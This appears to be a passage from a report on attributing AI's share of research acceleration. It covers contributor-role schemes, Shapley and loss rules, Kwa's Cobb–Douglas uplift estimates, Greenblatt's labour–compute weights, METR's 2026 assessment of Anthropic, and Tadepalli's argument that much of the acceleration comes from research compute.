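Scientific journals faced a version of this problem long before coding agents existed. The order of authors' names had become an unreliable guide to who did what, according to the Dublin Core Metadata Initiative (DCMI). Researchers and publishers began developing an alternative at workshops around 2012. The result was CRediT, which NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)* describes as 14 roles covering the main types of contribution to research. It became an American national standard in January 2022 (NISO, 2022).

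CRediT describes contributions by role. For experiment 412, researcher 17 would have the conceptualisation role, agents would have done most of the software, and researcher 31 might have handled validation by repeating the test at a larger size. Another role, resources, covers providing computing power. Authors can mark a contribution as lead, equal or supporting, but the scheme has no percentages, so it can't produce a figure for AI's share.

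A laboratory could adapt the scheme by recording an agent's part in each role next to the name of the person responsible. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), a paper about a kernel-writing contest, already has a section of this kind. People set the objective, the constraints and the rules for accepting a change. They also built the tests, gathered reference material, and switched between GPT and Claude models when progress stalled. The agents searched for faster implementations within those limits. A few sentences like these take minutes to write and contain information that can't be recovered from a token count.

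### Choosing a rule for the purpose

For judging people, a record of roles is better than any of the four rules, as long as someone who understands the work reads it. The loss rule is particularly unfair to individuals because their credit depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose a new model raises what AI and compute can produce without Researcher 17 from 2 units to 8, while all three together still produce 12. The researcher's loss figure drops from 10 to 4 for the same work. Shapley values have the same flaw in a milder form, with the researcher's value falling from 4.33 to 2.33.

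To set a budget, a manager needs to apply the loss rule on a smaller scale and estimate what the next $100,000 would add. Compute has the largest loss figure in the example, but that figure is for removing all the chips, which a manager rarely considers. If spending the $100,000 on chips would raise the gain from 12 to 12.5, and spending it on agents would raise the gain to 13, the money should go to agents. Shapley values are more useful when departments have to share a fixed cost or benefit, because the shares add up to the total. Charging in proportion to use is adequate for passing on the running costs of agents.

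Acceleration is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI. To estimate it, an analyst should use the loss without AI, measured in time as well as size. In the example, that loss is 6 of the 12 units, plus any delay in getting the other 6. The Shapley share of 19% would understate the acceleration.

Even so, a laboratory can't add up these losses across all its results to get AI's total contribution. Suppose two projects each yield 12 units with AI and would each yield 6 without it. The separate losses add up to 12. But without AI, the laboratory might have dropped one project and put both researchers and all the chips on the other, which would then yield 15. AI's contribution is then 24 − 15 = 9. The more freely a laboratory can move people and compute between projects, the more the sum of separate losses overstates AI's contribution.

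## Separating AI's share from compute and staff across a whole laboratory

A laboratory can move people and chips between projects, so it has to estimate AI's total contribution across the laboratory as a whole. Economists do this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs will produce. One such formula can use a rise in the amount of code to estimate how much each researcher achieves. Another can combine researchers with compute to estimate how fast the laboratory makes progress.

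### How easily one input replaces another

A production function needs an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, because an extra left shoe is useless without a right one, and high for butter and margarine, because a cook can use either. More precisely, if one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other and people choose the best mix, the elasticity is the percentage by which they increase the amount of the cheaper input relative to the other.

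When the elasticity is 1, the formula is a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Cotra's estimate of how much researcher uplift it takes to double progress uses this form. In this case, researchers who become faster at coding keep spending the same share of their time on it. If the elasticity is lower, they spend less time coding because they soon have all the code they can use. If it is higher, they spend more because the extra code can replace other kinds of work.

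### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa used these functions to ask what the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies about researcher uplift. (The company itself, as Anthropic has said, thinks the figure overstates the real gain.) The two inputs are code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that a new line of code is as useful as an old one, and that AI helps only with code. If $\beta$ is the share of time once spent coding and $M$ is the growth in code, the Cobb–Douglas version gives an uplift of

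$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

For other elasticities, let $\sigma$ be the elasticity and $g$ the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows $g$, but it has to be consistent with the eightfold rise:

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
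|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with the elasticity because the larger the speed-up in coding, the less time researchers spend on it. At an elasticity of 0.5, they code 23 times faster but spend only 17% of their time coding, and they use the hours saved for the work that was limiting their progress. At an elasticity of 2, they code less than five times faster but spend 83% of their time coding. Kwa considers elasticities much below 0.5 implausible, because coding would have to be enormously faster and take up almost none of the working day.

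This stability is partly luck, because the elasticity barely affects the estimate when code output has grown by about $e^2$, or 7.4 times, which is close to 8. If output had grown 20 times, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 at an elasticity of 2. Kwa's extrapolation already put Anthropic's growth above tenfold by the end of June, so the method will probably become less informative as code output keeps rising.

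The estimate is also much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. In the Cobb–Douglas version, the uplift is 2 if they spent a third of their time on code and 4 if they spent two thirds. Kwa uses one half, which is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says he is very unsure of it.

### Reasons the uplift could be lower

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code that a large training run depends on. Kwa therefore also tried a model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If each took up half of researchers' coding time before AI, the eightfold rise implies that low-stakes code became 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times, for an uplift of 2.49. The uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66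 if low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time. That range falls to about 1.8–2.1 if AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as handwritten code.

Some of the extra code may be nearly useless. Kwa's colleagues at METR now have agents do work they wouldn't have done by hand, such as diagramming how a project's tasks depend on one another or redoing a whole statistical analysis as a single sanity check. He argues that this work must still have some value. If agents make a task 25 times faster and a researcher with other things to do still finds it worth doing, then work that would take an hour by hand should be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour of core coding. This minimum is too low to rule out much.

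Kwa's conclusion that the extra code must be useful also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research. He acknowledges that they may write more code because it is convenient or fun. A commenter pointed out that someone who doubts that code can replace much other work would instead conclude that people are writing too much of it. The same commenter suspects that most of the new code is for products such as Claude Code. That code could be very good for Anthropic's business without speeding up its research.

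Another METR researcher, who read a draft, agreed that an uplift above 2 was plausible but thought Kwa relied too heavily on one metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise falls to about 2.7-fold, and the Cobb–Douglas uplift falls to 1.6.

On the other hand, the model includes only AI's help with code. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Taking these factors into account, Kwa suggests a central estimate of about 2.5.

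### From researcher uplift to the laboratory's pace

Kwa's uplift measures speed. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a company with a fourfold uplift would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have its staff work four times as fast.

Even such staff would have to wait for chips. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45:

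$$\text{research speed-up} = U^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $U$ is researcher uplift and $C$ is the growth in research compute. With compute unchanged, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace by $2.83^{0.55} = 1.77$, and his central estimate of 2.5 multiplies it by 1.66. The range of 1.8 to 2.1 that allows for longer code gives roughly 1.4 to 1.5. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

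Kwa thinks this explains why his estimate is higher than Anthropic's own. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the company put its acceleration "well short of" an AI-caused doubling of progress and described it as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. An uplift of 2.5 is compatible with a research speed-up well below 2.

Greenblatt's formula gives 3.5 as the uplift needed to double the rate at which a laboratory finds better methods, whereas Cotra's estimate of perhaps 10 is for doubling the rate at which the models themselves improve. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the models to improve twice as fast. Greenblatt's weights then imply an uplift of between 5.3 and 7.4, and Cotra goes higher to allow for good ideas running out sooner. Anthropic's threshold concerns the models, so the company would probably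 need an uplift above 3.5 to reach it. Cotra also mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly 12-fold uplift from internal models, though staff estimates of this kind have usually been too high.

Additional staff count as labour too, but with diminishing returns. If $N$ is the growth in headcount and $\lambda$ is a number below 1,

$$\text{research speed-up} = (U \times N^{\lambda})^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

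Suppose the hypothetical laboratory grew from 40 researchers to 60 and $\lambda$ were 0.5. The labour term would rise by a factor of $1.5^{0.5} = 1.22$, and the pace of research would rise by 12%. A laboratory that hired quickly and ignored this term would attribute that 12% increase to AI.

Growth in staff and compute doesn't automatically mean faster progress. Both were already growing before AI helped much, and Cotra explains that this growth roughly made up for ideas becoming harder to find, which kept progress steady. An analyst trying to explain an acceleration should therefore count only the growth in staff and compute beyond that earlier trend.

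An analyst with linked records could also easily adjust for compute twice. In the invented laboratory's July table, heavy users completed 1.15 times as many valid experiments as light users with similar compute budgets, so the ratio already reflects the wait for chips. Raising it to the power of 0.55, Greenblatt's weight, would wrongly shrink it to 1.08, because that weight applies to estimates of how much faster people work. The equivalent speedup in people's work here would be $1.15^{1/0.55}$, or about 1.29.

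### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Production functions show how much progress a given uplift should produce. METR worked mainly in the opposite direction, starting with how fast Anthropic's models had improved and then looking for the causes. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer list from METR, which also includes Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

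METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability index, though estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from an earlier figure of about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw the internal models' scores but didn't ask to try the models itself.

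METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With the same share, that figure would be 1.24 at the low end of the range METR wouldn't find surprising and 2.6 at the high end.

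The 1.9 figure comes from test scores and the dates models became available, not from usage data. Usage data could help only in determining what caused the acceleration. The public can't tell how much it contributed to the 80% figure because, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other companies speed up. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. So even a reader of the unredacted version might not arrive at 80%.

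*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access and free tokens. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual data requests.

### The August risk report

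METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company believed. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded twofold.

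METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thinks Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as roughly two. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it determines whether the result reaches the company's threshold. The calculation fits METR's view that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

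The August report seems to have rested on better evidence than the February one. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) asked Anthropic to publish indicators that would give earlier warning than staff surveys. It also criticised the company for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

Expectations changed quickly over the year. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment.

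### Whether something else bent the trend

Another possible explanation for the timing of the acceleration is that Anthropic got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun that year, that the scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models in mid-to-late 2024, and then continued at roughly the new rate. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models in the industry should by now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two.

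This fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025. Progress has stayed fast since then, and METR attributes most of the current pace to AI. But OpenAI's scores kept rising at their new rate while coding agents were still weak, so a lasting increase can happen without much help from them. The evidence is thin because each company has released only a few models and the scores are noisy.

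dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the scores also fit a one-off jump with Mythos, which may be a larger model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If so, AI could still be speeding up research, but by less than the single trend line suggests. A dozen or so points can't distinguish a jump from a steeper slope very well, particularly when the jump is recent.

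### Whether extra compute counts as an effect of AI

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but disputes how much of the credit should go to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is used for the large runs that produce models, but Tadepalli is concerned with the compute used for experiments.

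Greenblatt's formula shows why the incentive is strong. The gain from one more chip depends only on how much labour there is for each unit of compute:

$$\text{gain from one more unit of compute} \propto \left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{0.55}$$

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, each additional chip becomes $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, times as valuable. If the price of chips stays constant, the company gains by adding them until its compute has also doubled. In general, if AI multiplies researchers' productivity by $K$, the company multiplies its research compute by $K$, and the pace of research rises by a factor of $K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that increase comes from AI and 45% from the added compute.

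Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that applying the 55:45 split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained. It also quotes Anthropic staff whose remarks support the argument. One said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another said that only ideas and compute held them back, no longer code.

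The main weakness is the assumption that compute has a constant price. Chips are scarce, and a company that wants more for experiments has to buy them or take them from training and paying customers. If the cost of additional compute rises steeply, the company adds less of it, and AI's share of the gain is larger. But that cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute for AI's share to reach 80%. In that case, a company whose researchers had become twice as productive would have increased their compute by only about 24%.

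Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a frontier developer would not have made most of the adjustment after a year, since allocating compute is among its most important decisions. Giving labour a much larger weight, such as 0.9, would also bring the result closer to METR's. Tadepalli considers that implausible because Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute.

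Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the additional compute as an effect of AI, because that compute became worth having only once AI had made researchers faster. If so, the two may agree about what happened at Anthropic and disagree only about how to describe it. This is the mediator problem again, applied to a whole company instead of 40 researchers.

The invented laboratory shows how much the answers can differ. Its compute doubled between January and August while its staff stayed at 40. Suppose agents also doubled what each researcher could do.

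| What the laboratory has in August | Pace relative to January |
|---|---|
| January's chips, no agents | 1.00 |
| The new chips, no agents | 1.37 |
| January's chips and agents | 1.46 |
| The new chips and agents | 2.00 |

The same measurements can give agents different shares of the increase. If the laboratory would have bought the chips anyway, it would have reached 1.37 without agents, so agents account for 63%. If it bought the chips only because agents had made them worth buying, it would have stayed at 1.00, so agents account for all of the increase. The logarithmic split gives agents 55%.

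The right choice depends on what the number is for. A forecast of how fast the laboratory will move if nobody intervenes should include the chips that agents make worth buying. A government considering a limit on research compute needs to know the pace agents would achieve without those chips, which is 1.46 in this example. Tadepalli argues that a large role for compute strengthens the case for such limits.

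Anthropic's threshold falls in between, since it separates out growth in compute but requires only "much of" the doubling to come from AI. A share of 44% could arguably qualify, so even if Tadepalli's argument is correct, it doesn't by itself put the company below the threshold.

### What joined records could settle

Capability scores rise in the same way whether the cause is agents, chips or a new training method. Linked records contain the dates and quantities needed to separate these causes. Anthropic's proposed public measures include AI's share of research and how the company allocates compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Company-wide totals would help, but resolving the dispute between METR and Tadepalli requires records for individual teams.

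The job scheduler records when each team's allocation of chips changed, and the usage log records when its use of agents rose. If allocations grew mostly in teams that had recently started using agents heavily, the extra compute was probably a response to AI. If the company ordered the chips and assigned them to teams before the agents were useful, the compute should be counted separately from AI's contribution. If research compute never rose above its earlier trend, Tadepalli's argument doesn't apply to that company.

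A laboratory could also estimate the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of assuming them. In July's table, light users with large compute budgets completed three times as many experiments as light users with small ones, and among heavy users the ratio was 2.3. If a large budget is four times a small one, compute would have a weight of about 0.79 among light users ($\ln 3 / \ln 4$) and 0.61 among heavy users, both well above Greenblatt's 0.45. Those figures are probably too high, because the laboratory may give chips to its most productive people, and because more experiments don't necessarily mean proportionally more progress. The laboratory could get a better estimate by following teams whose compute allocation changed for reasons unrelated to their productivity, such as a delayed chip delivery, and by counting changes accepted into core training runs as well as experiments.

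Kwa's estimate would improve with data that a laboratory could collect quite easily. He notes that comparing how researchers divided their time before and after AI would narrow down the elasticity, which is close to 1 if they still spend about half their time on code. The older records would also show whether the original figure of one half was right, which matters more. Links from merged code to experiments could then separate research code from product code and unused tools. If only half of the new code was related to research, an eightfold rise in total code could mean a much smaller rise in research code.

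The model registry could help test nostalgebraist's explanation. Each core training run since mid-2025 should have a list of accepted changes with an estimated gain for each. A few large gains from scaling up reinforcement learning, with little agent work behind them, would suggest that Anthropic had caught up with a method OpenAI already used. Many smaller gains that researchers found with agents would support METR's view. Agents may also have helped build the systems for large-scale reinforcement learning, so the analyst would need to follow the links back to those systems.

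Linked dates would also show how long AI assistance takes to affect a finished model, a delay that dprkay expects to be fairly long. If changes are usually accepted four months after the agent session that produced them, a model that staff began using in February can't have contributed much to a model that finished training in April. Any acceleration in the April model would then have to come from earlier agents or from something other than AI.
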